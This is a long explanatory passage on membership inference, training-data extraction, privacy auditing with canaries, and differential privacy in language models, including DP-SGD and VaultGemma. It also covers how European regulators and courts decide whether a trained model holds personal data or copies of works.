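People who sue AI developers would like to use membership inference as evidence. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that it can't prove a commercial model was trained on an ordinary text. To convince a judge, the text's owner must show that the attack would rarely flag the text if the company had trained the same model without it. Measuring that rate requires training such models, but an outsider doesn't know the rest of the training data or the exact procedure, and couldn't afford to repeat the training anyway.

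Researchers have tried several substitutes, and Zhang and colleagues find a flaw in each:

- The owner can test texts published after the model's cutoff date. But the model may find newer texts harder for reasons unrelated to training.
- The owner can compare texts from just before and just after the cutoff. This works only for a narrow window of time, and the company may have crawled that particular source months earlier.
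- The owner can compare the published text with unpublished drafts. But publication changes the rest of the web. Suppose J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and might equally have written about "Leo Osborne". A model trained on Wikipedia and none of her books would still find "Harry Potter" far more likely.

Banaei and colleagues measured an effect like the one in the Harry Potter example. Scientific papers they had never inserted in the training data also became more predictable, because the model had trained on so many similar papers. This increase in predictability was nearly twice as large as the additional increase from inserting a particular paper. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, had already found that attacks often flag close neighbors of real training records, and noted that an accused developer could use this to discredit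 an auditor in court. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026) concluded that the signals these attacks rely on come mostly from differences in wording and source.

"Cannot prove" is a little too strong as a general rule. Banaei and colleagues came close to the missing comparison because OLMo's training data and recipe are public. For a closed model, only the developer could do the same, and a developer with complete records could search the data for the text instead. The argument therefore applies most strongly where people most want to use the attacks, against a company that won't say what it trained on.

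One remedy is to plant a canary before publication. A news site could draw a nine-digit number at random, hide it in an article's code, and later check its rank among all the possible numbers, as when measuring exposure. If the model did not train on the article, the real number is no more likely to rank high than any other. The chance that it lands in the top *k* by luck is therefore at most:

false-positive rate ≤ *k* / (number of possible canaries)

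If a site picks its canary's number at random from a billion possibilities, counting a rank in the top million as a detection gives a false-positive rate of at most one in 1,000. The test doesn't require training another model. But the choice must be random and must not affect anything else in the training data, so the canary should be a meaningless string that no reader will quote. A company that strips hidden code from web pages would also remove the canary, so the test would find nothing.

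*Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) describes canaries that steer a model's answers on particular topics and are meant to survive rewording. The reported AUC stayed above 0.86 after complete paraphrasing. For a court, the detection rate at a very low false-positive rate would be more useful than AUC, which averages over all false-positive rates.

Dana can't plant a canary in a message she has already sent, but the last four digits of her card are close to an accidental one. Even if a model ranked those digits first, that would not prove that the company used this message, because she may have sent the same digits to someone else.

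Zhang and colleagues also accept long verbatim extraction as proof.

### Turning attacks into measurements

A developer can plant canaries in its training data and knows which ones went in. It can then run a privacy audit by attacking the model to measure how much the model reveals about that data.

In differential privacy, a number called ε states the cap on any one record's influence, and smaller values mean stronger protection. Audits are especially useful here because the mathematical proof gives a maximum for ε, while an attack gives a minimum. Leaving aside statistical error and a small correction term:

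ε ≥ ln(true-positive rate / false-positive rate)

If an attack catches 20 percent of the canaries at a false-positive rate of 1 percent, ε must be at least ln 20, or about 3. A developer that had promised an ε of 2 would then know that its proof or its code was wrong. Researchers have found bugs that broke the privacy guarantee in several implementations.

An auditor has to train hundreds of models to estimate the two rates directly. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) describes an audit that needs only one. The auditor prepares many canaries, includes or excludes each by a coin flip, and trains the model. The auditor then guesses that the canaries with the highest scores were included and those with the lowest were excluded, and makes no guess about the rest. If the guarantee holds, the probability that each guess is correct is at most *e*^ε /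 (*e*^ε + 1), which is 50 percent when ε is 0 and 73 percent when ε is 1.

Suppose 800 of 1,000 guesses are correct. Subtracting about 39 to allow for luck at 95 percent confidence leaves 761, or 76.1 percent. ε is therefore at least ln(0.761 / 0.239), or about 1.16.

Steinke and colleagues audited a model trained on CIFAR-10 with a proven maximum ε of 4. With access to the weights throughout training, they measured an ε of at least 1.8, so the true value could lie anywhere between 1.8 and 4.

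*Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) notes that single-run audits take less compute but can give looser bounds, and *Detectability without Interference* (2026) stresses that audit results depend heavily on the choice of canaries. One single-run audit in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) used 500 mislabeled photographs as canaries. A defense filtered out about 75 percent of them, and the measured ε fell substantially. The defense protects records that look like mistakes, but the lower ε is little evidence of protection for ordinary records that pass through the filter.

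The auditor's other choices matter just as much. Annamalai and De Cristofaro, in *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, audited models with a proven ε of 10. They call their audit black-box because the auditor sees only the finished model and not the steps of training. The auditor also chooses the record to test and the weights from which training starts, and trains 200 models, half of them with the record. By first training on similar images, Annamalai and De Cristofaro found starting weights that ordinary records would hardly change, so that the test record stood out:

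| Data | Proven maximum ε | Measured with ordinary starting weights | Measured with specially chosen starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10 | 3.41 | 6.48 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 10 | 0.69 | 4.96 |

An auditor who tried only ordinary starting weights on CIFAR-10 might have concluded that the model was about as private as one with an ε below 1. Audits with different starting weights may give different results partly because a model can leak more from some starting weights than from others. But the privacy guarantee has to cover all starting weights, including those of a pretrained model from someone else.

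### How often a record appears

Dana's phone number may appear on one web page but ten times in a shop's support logs if her email signature includes it. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) studied this kind of repetition in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*. They planted email addresses and phone numbers between one and 50 times in the fine-tuning data of four models with one to two billion weights, and trained the models on that data for three epochs. Then they gave each model the text that came just before an address or number and checked whether it produced that address or number.

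The results differed widely between models. At ten copies, Google's Gemma 2 revealed 88 percent of the planted details and Meta's Llama 3.2 revealed 64 percent. The newer Gemma 3 revealed almost none at ten copies but 62 percent at 50. A company can't treat another company's test as evidence about its own product, even if the data are similar.

Noor and colleagues also tried clipping, which limits how far any one example can push the weights. It delayed leaks in Llama 3.2 but raised Gemma 3's leak rate at 50 copies from 62 to 83 percent. With differentially private training at an ε of 5, they extracted nothing in 9,600 tests, but some models became much less accurate. Llama 3.2's accuracy on a standard reasoning task fell from 79 to 47 percent.

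Membership scores were a poor guide to which details would leak. One recent attack distinguished training records from others almost perfectly in some tests, with AUCs above 0.96, but its AUC for predicting which training records could be extracted was 0.544, barely better than guessing. An audit that reports only membership scores can therefore miss the people most at risk of having their details repeated.

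### PANAME

Most of these methods exist as research code. In June 2025, the French data protection authority, CNIL, launched a project to build a shared software library for privacy audits. CNIL's *PANAME* (2025) gives three reasons for the project: the research is scattered, the code needs a lot of work before companies can use it, and there is no standard way to run the tests. PEReN, a government unit of digital experts, is the main developer. ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, and IPoP, a French research project, are also partners. They plan to make all or part of the library open source.

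The legal reason is that European regulators very often expect a company to show that a model resists such attacks before calling it anonymous.

In early 2026, CNIL's *Appel à manifestation d’intérêt (AMI)* (2026) invited companies, laboratories and public bodies to try the library on their own models. Participation was unpaid. The first tests were scheduled for April and the library's publication for the autumn. Applicants had to describe what the library could access, such as a model's outputs, loss or gradients. They were also asked whether they could supply reference models and, if not, why not. LiRA depends on such models, so a small company that can't train them would have to use weaker tests.

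CNIL also told participants not to base any decision about an individual on the results, a sensible rule given the error rates for single records.

### When no attack succeeds

As with extraction, a successful attack proves a leak if its false-positive rate is valid, but a failed attack may have been too weak. An auditor who tested the CIFAR-10 model with the simple loss attack, at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, would have found no training photographs and might have approved the model. LiRA found 8.4 percent of the training photographs in the same kind of test.

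More tests of the same kind don't solve this. By a common rule of thumb, no successes in 9,600 independent tests would mean that the attack works less than about once in 3,000 tries. That estimate would apply only to the attack Noor and colleagues used, not to a cleverer prompt or a different kind of record. They say that their result does not show extraction to be impossible.

The models also had a mathematical guarantee, differential privacy, which holds even against attacks nobody has tried. But it applied to each training example separately. For a phone number that appears in 50 examples, the limit on ε grows from 5 to as much as 250, which is too weak to rule out practically anything. The failed attacks are therefore almost the only evidence that the most often repeated details are safe.

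## Whether a trained model counts as anonymous in law

Regulators have to decide from this kind of uncertain evidence whether a model is anonymous. The GDPR applies to personal data but not to anonymous data, so a company's duties toward Dana depend partly on which kind its model contains.

### Personal, pseudonymous and anonymous data

Under the GDPR, information is personal data if it relates to an identified or identifiable person. Dana's message to the shop is personal data because it contains her name.

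If the shop replaces her name with "customer 5521" and keeps a separate list matching codes to customers, the message becomes pseudonymous. Nobody can attribute it to her without additional information, which the shop has, so for the shop the message is still personal data.

Data are anonymous only if neither the company nor anyone else can identify the person by "means reasonably likely to be used". Deleting the list of codes may not be enough. Thousands of people could have written "My parcel never came", but if Dana added that it held a trombone for a particular school's orchestra, a colleague might recognize her.

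If a model's weights hold personal data, the GDPR covers storing the model, running it and passing it on. Anyone who does this needs a legal basis, must keep the model secure, and must inform the people whose data it holds and respect their rights, including the right to erasure. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to the model itself, but still covers the original training and any personal data in users' chats.

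The model's status also matters if the developer broke the law during training. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national regulators, considers three cases in EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024):

- The model holds personal data and its developer uses it. The unlawful training may make this use unlawful too.
- The model holds personal data and another company uses it. That company should have checked where the data came from and whether a regulator or court had found a violation.
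- The developer made the model anonymous before anyone used it. The GDPR doesn't apply to running the model, so the unlawful training doesn't affect its use.

Regulators can fine a developer, order it to delete the training data or, if that is proportionate, order it to delete the model. Companies therefore have a strong incentive to claim that their models are anonymous.

### The test in Opinion 28/2024

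The EDPB gives no blanket answer. It concludes that models trained on personal data "cannot, in all cases, be considered anonymous", and asks regulators to judge each one separately. Some models can never qualify, such as one fine-tuned to imitate a particular person's voice. For a model that isn't designed to provide personal data from its training set, two likelihoods must both be insignificant "for any data subject":

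1. the likelihood that someone extracts personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, including by methods that succeed only some of the time;
2. the likelihood that someone obtains such data through queries, whether or not they meant to.

The opinion sets no numerical threshold for "insignificant". Regulators should consider the training data and method, who can reach the model, what else those people know, how much time and money extraction would take, and current and developing technology. They should also consider people without authorized access, such as a thief. A tool for a few employees may need less testing than a public chatbot, but both assessments should cover direct access to the model.

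Because the legal test protects "any data subject", a low average risk of disclosure isn't enough. A model that protects 999,999 customers fails if a simple prompt produces one other customer's card number. An audit that makes only one extraction attempt per record isn't enough either, because an attacker can easily make hundreds.

How the test treats membership inference is less clear. The EDPB mentions it as a risk and lists it among the attacks to test, but the two likelihoods concern obtaining personal data. At least in a case like the HIV clinic's, a regulator would have good reason to count membership inference.

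### What a developer has to show

A developer can't simply assert that its model is anonymous. If its documents don't show that it took effective measures, a regulator can conclude that it has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance. Technical opacity therefore works against the developer, which has to produce evidence about weights it can't read. The EDPB suggests that regulators look for:

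- the sources of the training data, and what the developer did to leave out, filter or pseudonymize personal data;
- the training method, including steps against overfitting and the use of techniques such as differential privacy;
- the data protection impact assessment, or the reasons for not doing one, and any advice from the company's data protection officer;
- code reviews or audits confirming that the developer built the model as planned;
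- the amount of training data relative to the number of weights;
- attack tests, with who ran them, when, how and with what results;
- what the developer told customers about the remaining risks.

Tests of a model's anonymity could include membership inference, regurgitation of training data and attempts to reconstruct that data. The list is neither mandatory nor complete, and no single test on it determines whether a model is anonymous. The EDPB also warns that passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks tested.

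In July 2025, France's regulator, CNIL, published a more practical procedure, available in English as *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026). It lists warning signs that a model may have memorized personal data. A model fine-tuned on support chats would show several, including names in the data, unusual records, duplicates and the ability to generate similar text. Sometimes one sign is enough to require an attack test, as in CNIL's example of a model that predicts lung cancer from pollution, where some areas have so few patients that an attacker might work out who has the disease. A model with no warning signs isn't necessarily safe.

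CNIL recommends starting with easy attacks and moving on to harder ones. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a language model on pseudonymized medical reports, and simple prompts recover personal data from the public text used in earlier training but none of the reports. The hospital may stop testing, but it then has to assume that the reports are just as easy to extract, or it can continue with harder attacks to measure the risk to the reports separately.

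A company can also build a protective system around a model that isn't anonymous. If users can't reach or copy the model, and filters and access limits make it sufficiently unlikely that anyone could extract personal data through the system, using the system may fall outside the GDPR. The company must run attack tests on the whole system before claiming this. A shop could then use a support chatbot without processing the personal data in the model's weights, while the developer that stores those weights would still be processing that data. Experience with output filters such as Gemini's suggests it will be hard to show that extraction is sufficiently unlikely for a public chatbot.

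### Hamburg's argument that models store no personal data

Hamburg's data protection authority, HmbBfDI, had taken the opposite view in July 2024. HmbBfDI's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) argues as follows:

1. Training splits texts into tokens, and the model keeps numbers that describe how tokens relate to one another, not the texts. The name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller".
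2. Information is personal only if it relates to a particular person. An IP address or a vehicle number does so because its function is to point to someone or to something they own. A token, or a statistical link between tokens, has no such function.
3. A model that outputs someone's details is generating new text, which may match the training data by coincidence.
4. Extraction usually takes deliberate attacks, which may require disproportionate effort or be illegal. They are therefore not means reasonably likely to be used.

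Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) concluded that storing a language model isn't processing personal data, that people can't demand that their data be deleted from the model itself, and that a company may use a model even if its developer trained it unlawfully. In its view, the GDPR still applies to training, prompts and answers.

The first premise is broadly accurate, but it proves little. A computer stores an ordinary email as bytes, none of which reveals anything about Dana by itself. The EDPB points out that encoded information can still relate to a person. HmbBfDI replies that a model differs from an encrypted file because no key restores all of its training data. That is true, but recovering only Dana's record still exposes Dana. In *Language models with and without personal data*, the law firm VISCHER treats the prompt as the key and asks, for each application, whether anyone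 is reasonably likely to use it.

The second premise fails because it considers tokens and their links one at a time. Carlini and colleagues recovered credit card and social security numbers from models trained on the Enron emails. General patterns of English can't predict those numbers, so the weights, taken together, must have held information about particular people.

The third premise is a fair warning about lucky guesses, but coincidence can't explain thousands of consecutive words from a novel.

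The fourth premise is the hardest to dismiss. HmbBfDI knew of Nasr and colleagues' $200 attack on ChatGPT, but objected that this sum covered only the queries, not the expertise, the time or the comparison with web text. However, the researchers needed that comparison to prove that the data were genuine, whereas a scammer can check a phone number by calling it. Extraction also does not always require an attack. Pesch (2025), in *Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der BfDI zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten*, notes that chatbot users can obtain training data with prompts as simple as "Who is…".

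Still, a message that appeared once among trillions of words may be impossible for any realistic attacker to extract. Pesch accepts that a model can be legally anonymous even if personal data can be extracted from it, as long as identification isn't reasonably likely. The fourth premise may therefore hold for some models, but it doesn't support a general rule that language models store no personal data.

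HmbBfDI has since abandoned that rule. Pesch cites two independent sources who reported that it did so explicitly at a court hearing in Cologne in May 2025 about Meta's AI training. Days later, HmbBfDI told users in *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025) that training data are "irrevocably incorporated" into models. Its annual report, *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2025*, says that the EDPB's opinion has replaced the 2024 position, though the authority still concentrates on safeguards around a model.

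The same report describes a similar argument about software that Hamburg's police are having trained on footage from two public squares to flag dangerous movements. The developer told HmbBfDI that the model stores only abstract parameters, and that the local footage is too small a share of the training data for anyone to reconstruct it. The footage may be impossible to reconstruct, since the software flags movements rather than generating images, but its small share of the data is a poor reason to think so. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that a language model memorized 20 rare secrets more strongly when they were part of a larger dataset.

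### Data that only one party can identify

An EU court case has complicated the idea that data are either personal for everyone or anonymous for everyone. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Several people complained that the SRB hadn't told them Deloitte would receive their data.

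The Court of Justice ruled on the case, EDPS v SRB, in September 2025. CJEU's *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (2025) summarizes three findings:

- A personal opinion relates to the person who holds it, without any further study of its content, purpose or effects.
- Pseudonymized data are not necessarily personal data for everyone. They may not be for a recipient who can't identify the people concerned.
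- The duty to inform people depends on what the original collector can identify when it collects the data. The SRB therefore had to tell them about Deloitte, whatever Deloitte itself could identify.

The second finding has limits, because the data would be personal for Deloitte if the firm had the key or could identify people by cross-checking other information (Data Protection Report, *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law*, 2025).

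The case wasn't about AI models, but its reasoning could apply to training data. If the shop sends a developer Dana's complaint with a code in place of her name, the complaint may be personal data for the shop but not for the developer. The shop would still have to tell Dana who receives it. The ruling helps the developer much less if the filter missed her name and the model can repeat it, because then no one has to reverse a code to identify her.

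In November 2025, the European Commission proposed writing a similar approach into the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. Under the proposal, information would not be personal for an organization that has no reasonably likely means of identifying the person, even if a later recipient could. The proposal also states that companies may, subject to safeguards, develop and operate AI on the basis of their legitimate interests, which doesn't require consent. In February 2026, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor urged legislators to reject the new definition.

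Reform has been slow in the EU and Germany. *Stiftungsbrief Sommer 2026* (2026), from the German data protection foundation Stiftung Datenschutz, covers it under a heading that means "The reform isn't getting going". The existing definition of personal data applies unless the European Parliament and the member states agree on a new one. The proposed definition might help a company that runs another developer's model and has no practical way to extract names from it. It would probably help the developer less, because a developer with both the weights and the training data can extract personal data more easily than almost anyone else.

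### Is a model a copy?

Courts in copyright cases face a similar question about whether a model contains a copy of the works it memorized. Two courts gave opposite answers a week apart in November 2025.

The High Court in London ruled against the photo agency Getty Images, finding that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. A regional court in Munich ruled for GEMA, a German music rights society, finding that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics that ChatGPT had reproduced. The High Court gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025, and the Munich judgment was also open to appeal.

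The GEMA and Getty rulings conflict less than they appear to, because the claims and the evidence differed. GEMA showed that simple prompts produced the lyrics. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was an infringing copy because of how Stability AI had made it, not because it stored Getty's photographs.

In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Cooper and Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor who has represented AI companies, predict that courts will find a copy of a work in a model only if the work is easy to extract. They think this outcome is unsatisfying as policy but the most likely one under current law. US courts had not decided the question when Cooper and Lemley wrote the paper.

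If they are right, much of what Llama 3.1 70B memorized of *The Da Vinci Code* wouldn't count as a copy, because nobody could realistically extract it. The GDPR test would also disregard an attack that unrealistic, but it is stricter in that extraction can be reasonably likely without being straightforward. It also covers a single phone number, which copyright doesn't protect. A model could therefore contain no copies under copyright law and still contain personal data.

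### A model that leaks only under a later attack

Suppose a company tests its customer-support model against every attack known in 2026, recovers no training data, documents the tests and releases the model as anonymous. Two years later, someone publishes a prompt that makes the model output customers' messages.

From then on, the model is no longer anonymous if people are reasonably likely to use the new prompt. The EDPB's test depends on the technology available at the time of processing, and a company processes whatever data a model holds for as long as it stores or runs the model. HmbBfDI reads the opinion the same way and says the claim of anonymity must hold throughout the model's use. The problem also exists outside AI. *Re-identification attacks and data protection law* (Lodie, 2023) describes how better attacks can turn supposedly anonymous datasets into personal data.

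CNIL tells developers to recheck their analysis regularly and prepare for such a leak. When one occurs, the developer should stop further extraction, try to find out whether anyone has already used the weakness, and record what happened. If the leak puts people at risk, the developer must notify CNIL within 72 hours, and if the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected. CNIL may require the developer to retrain or withdraw the model.

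CNIL says the developer may escape liability if its original analysis was sufficient and well documented, the new attack resulted from an unforeseeable advance, and the developer responded properly. It is hard to decide what counts as unforeseeable. Researchers had already extracted training data from other models, so it was foreseeable that some prompt would make ChatGPT recite its training data, even though few people would have predicted that asking it to repeat a word forever would do so. A company that relied only on failed attacks to show that its model was anonymous would therefore have a weak defense.

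The consequences also depend on how the company released the model. A company that offers only a chatbot can block the new prompt or take the product offline, but one that published the weights can't recall the copies, and everyone who downloaded one may hold personal data without knowing it. Regulators therefore have good reason to demand stronger evidence of anonymity before a company publishes weights.

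## Differential privacy: limiting what one record can change

Differential privacy (DP) mathematically limits how much any one record can affect a model. If developers apply it correctly during training, the limit holds whatever attack someone tries, so it gives them stronger evidence of privacy than failed attacks do.

### The definition

Suppose a company could train a model on a dataset that includes Dana's message, and again on the same dataset without it. Training involves random choices, so either dataset could lead to many different models. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, use the standard definition. A training procedure *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets *d* and *d*′ that differ in one record, and for any set of results *S*:

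Pr[*M*(*d*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε · Pr[*M*(*d*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

*S* can be any outcome Dana might worry about, such as a model that completes her card number. If her message is included, the probability of that outcome is at most *e*^ε times what it would be without the message, plus a small allowance, δ. This allowance has to be tiny, because a procedure that published one randomly chosen record out of *n* could meet the definition with a δ of about 1/*n*. Abadi and colleagues therefore recommend a δ smaller than 1/*n*.

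Suppose an insurer thinks there is a 1 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 99, that a clinic trained its model on Dana's record. If we ignore δ, studying the model can multiply those odds by at most *e*^ε. At an ε of 2, they rise to at most 7.4 to 99, a probability of about 7 percent. At an ε of 10, they can reach 22,026 to 99, a probability of over 99 percent.

The same factor limits extraction. If a model trained without Dana's message would produce the right four digits one time in 10,000, training on the message can raise that chance by a factor of at most *e*^ε:

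| ε | A 1% suspicion can rise to at most | A 1-in-10,000 guess (four digits) | A 1-in-a-billion guess (nine digits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 1 in 3,700 | 1 in 370 million |
| 2 | 6.9% | 1 in 1,350 | 1 in 135 million |
| 5 | 60% | 1 in 67 | 1 in 6.7 million |
| 10 | 99.6% | No useful limit | 1 in 45,000 |

An ε of 10 guarantees almost no protection against membership inference, but it still makes it unlikely that someone will extract a long random number in one try. These are worst-case limits, and audits usually measure less leakage than the proof allows.

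DP limits only what a model learns from Dana's own record. It can't stop a model from correctly guessing a detail, such as a work email address, about someone who isn't in the training data. It also doesn't protect the copy of Dana's message in the company's chat logs.

### Why nobody has to understand the network

Abadi and colleagues decided against training a model normally and then adding random noise to the finished weights, because nobody has a useful, precise account of how those weights depend on each training record. Without one, the noise would have to be large enough to hide a record's influence in the worst case, and that much noise would ruin the model.

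They add the noise during training instead, when a record can affect the model only through its gradient, a list of numbers that a program can measure and shrink without knowing what they mean. DP also has a property called immunity to post-processing, which means that further calculations on a differentially private result can't weaken the guarantee if they don't go back to the data. *Adversary Instantiation* (2021) uses this property to explain why updating a model with noisy gradients is safe. The weights come from those gradients and the chatbot's answers come from the weights, so the limit covers both. It holds even if an attacker has the weights, knows the training method and controls all the other training data.

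*PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) argues that differential privacy is the wrong protection for most products because it defends against someone who has the model's weights, while a deployed model reveals only its outputs. This is a fair objection to the drawbacks of differential privacy if the weights never leave the company. The objection is weaker for models whose weights are public or that run on customers' phones, and a company can't be sure that nobody will steal the weights it keeps private.

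### DP-SGD, step by step

The usual method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. It modifies ordinary training as follows:

1. **Sample a batch.** The program includes each record in the next batch with a small probability *q*, independently of the others.
2. **Compute each record's gradient.** Ordinary training needs only the average for the batch, but DP-SGD needs a separate gradient *g* for every record.
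3. **Clip it.** If the gradient is longer than a chosen limit *C*, the program scales it down to length *C*: *g* / max(1, ‖*g*‖ / *C*).
4. **Add noise.** The program adds up the clipped gradients and adds Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with standard deviation σ*C* to each number in the total.
5. **Update the weights.** It divides the noisy total by the expected batch size and takes a step in the direction that should lower the loss.
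6. **Account for the privacy cost.** A separate calculation tracks how much ε the steps have used so far.

Suppose *C* is 1 and σ is 4. Dana's message is unusual, so its gradient has a length of 8, and clipping scales it down to 1. A more ordinary message has a gradient of length 0.5, which clipping leaves unchanged. Dana's message can shift the total by at most 1, while the noise in any direction has a standard deviation of 4. But if 10,000 messages each push the total by 0.1 in the same direction, they shift it by 1,000, far more than the noise does. The model can therefore learn that customers with missing parcels want refunds without learning much about one customer's card.

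Both clipping and noise are necessary. Clipping alone does not guarantee privacy, because an attacker who knew every other record could still work out what Dana's record contributed. Random sampling also helps, because an attacker doesn't know which batches included Dana's message.

The method used to calculate ε can greatly change the stated value without changing the model. Abadi and colleagues give an example with 10,000 steps, each using about 1 percent of the data, with σ at 4 and δ at 0.00001. The best general theorem at the time gave an ε of 9.34. Using their own method, which takes account of the shape of the noise, they proved an ε of 1.26 for the same training. The insurer's 1 percent suspicion could rise to at most 99 percent under the first bound and 3.4 percent under the second. A published ε is the best limit that someone has proved, and the true one may be lower.

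The proof also applies only to the steps included in its analysis, and only if the code implements them correctly. In *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy*, Balle and McKenna (2025) write that DP-SGD requires a lot of computation and is difficult to implement correctly and efficiently. Their software library provides tested versions of the steps above and auditing tools.

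### VaultGemma and the privacy unit

Most private training of language models starts from a model that somebody else trained without DP. Google trained VaultGemma, released with open weights in September 2025, with DP from the start of pretraining. The model has 1 billion weights, and its training data was the same mixture of web pages, code and scientific articles used for Gemma 2, about 13 trillion tokens. According to the technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), ε is at most 2.0 and δ is at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, or about one in nine billion.

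Those numbers mean little without the privacy unit, which is whatever counts as "one record" in the definition. For VaultGemma, the unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google split long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together, so a unit might be a third of an article or a dozen forum posts. If Dana's phone number appears in only one sequence, the full guarantee applies to it. Sinha and McKenna (2025) write in the *VaultGemma* announcement that the model "essentially does not know" a fact that occurs in only one sequence. That is slightly too strong, since an ε of 2 allows an outcome to become 7.4 times as likely, but the chance of the model producing a particular phone number is so small to begin with that it stays tiny even after that increase.

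The guarantee weakens when the same information occurs in several sequences. Google sampled some documents more than once, up to seven times in the worst case, and counted each copy as a separate unit. For *k* sequences together, the standard calculation multiplies ε by *k*:

| Sequences with the same information | Limit on ε for all of them | A 1% suspicion can rise to at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6.9% |
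| 2 | 4 | 36% |
| 3 | 6 | 80% |
| 7 | 14 | 99.99% |

The allowance δ grows even faster, to δ(1 + *e*^ε + … + *e*^((*k*−1)ε)). For seven copies it rises from about one in nine billion to about one in 48,000. Google sampled documents from most of its sources fewer than three times, so seven copies are the exception. But the same information can also appear in many different documents. If dozens of people-search sites list Dana's home address, each listing is likely to fall in a different sequence, and the guarantee provides practically no assurance that the model hasn't learned the address. Sinha and McKenna acknowledge that VaultGemma can generally provide a fact that many of its training sequences contain.

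The model did better in practice than these limits require. Google ran the standard extraction test on about a million training passages, and the model reproduced none of them, either exactly or with up to 10 percent of the text changed. All the earlier Gemma models, trained without DP, had memorized a detectable amount. But the test makes only one attempt per passage, so the proof is better evidence for information in a single sequence.

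No larger language model pretrained entirely with DP appears to have been released since VaultGemma. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, McKenna et al., June 2026) still presented VaultGemma as the example of DP at production scale, and researchers studying private pretraining also used it that autumn.

### What the noise costs

**Computing power.** Noise matters less when it is divided among more records, so private training needs huge batches. VaultGemma's averaged about 518,000 sequences. Google ran 100,000 updates on 2,048 chips, processing roughly 53 trillion tokens, or about four passes through the data. It also shortened the sequences so that it could process more of them per batch. Because the dataset was so large, each sequence had only about a one in 25,000 chance of being in any given batch. That low probability let Google prove an ε of 2 using noise with a standard deviation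 of only 0.61 times the clipping limit.

*Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) works out how best to divide a fixed amount of computing power under DP. The main practical lesson is to train a much smaller model with much larger batches than usual. Relaxing ε soon brings little improvement unless the developer also adds data or computing power, so a small company with only a few thousand support chats can't make up for the shortage by accepting a slightly weaker guarantee.

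**Accuracy.** Google compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, a model of the same size trained without DP, and with GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which has 1.5 billion weights:

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |

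Google concludes that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier. That seems fair, though VaultGemma trails even GPT-2 on HellaSwag. In relative terms, VaultGemma trails Gemma 3 most on general knowledge. Many trivia answers appear in only a handful of documents, and DP makes it hard to learn anything from so few.

**Small groups.** DP-SGD can't distinguish a secret from a useful fact that few people mention. *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2019) found that DP-SGD reduced accuracy much more for underrepresented groups. A model that classified faces by gender was already less accurate for Black faces than for white ones, and DP-SGD widened the gap. The paper found similar effects in other image tasks and in text sentiment analysis.

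They attribute the effect to both clipping and noise. Examples from a small group often have larger gradients because the model still gets them wrong, so clipping removes more of their influence on the model. The group also has fewer examples to outweigh the noise. This fits Feldman's argument that the most accurate model has to memorize rare examples. DP prevents that memorization whether the example is Dana's card number or one of the few complaints a shop receives in Welsh.

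**False statements.** A model that had failed to learn a fact might simply leave it out. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, found that privately trained models tend to make something up instead. They fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 355 on AI and science that were written after its original training data ended. Then they gave it the titles of those 355, had it write the articles, split the results into single claims and used another model to check each claim against the real article. The table shows the average percentage of claims that were correct:

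| Training | Articles on AI | Articles on science |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned without DP | 37.7 | 56.1 |
| Fine-tuned with ε = 16 | 33.8 | 53.6 |
| Fine-tuned with ε = 8 | 31.6 | 53.5 |
| Not fine-tuned | 32.9 | 52.1 |

On the AI articles, the model with an ε of 8 scored no better than the model that had never seen them. The differences from ordinary fine-tuning were statistically significant, except on the AI articles at an ε of 16. The automatic checker agreed only moderately with people about which claims the articles supported, but human reviewers found the same pattern in a sample of the AI articles. Among the better articles, they judged 54 percent of claims supported without DP and 32 percent with an ε of 16.

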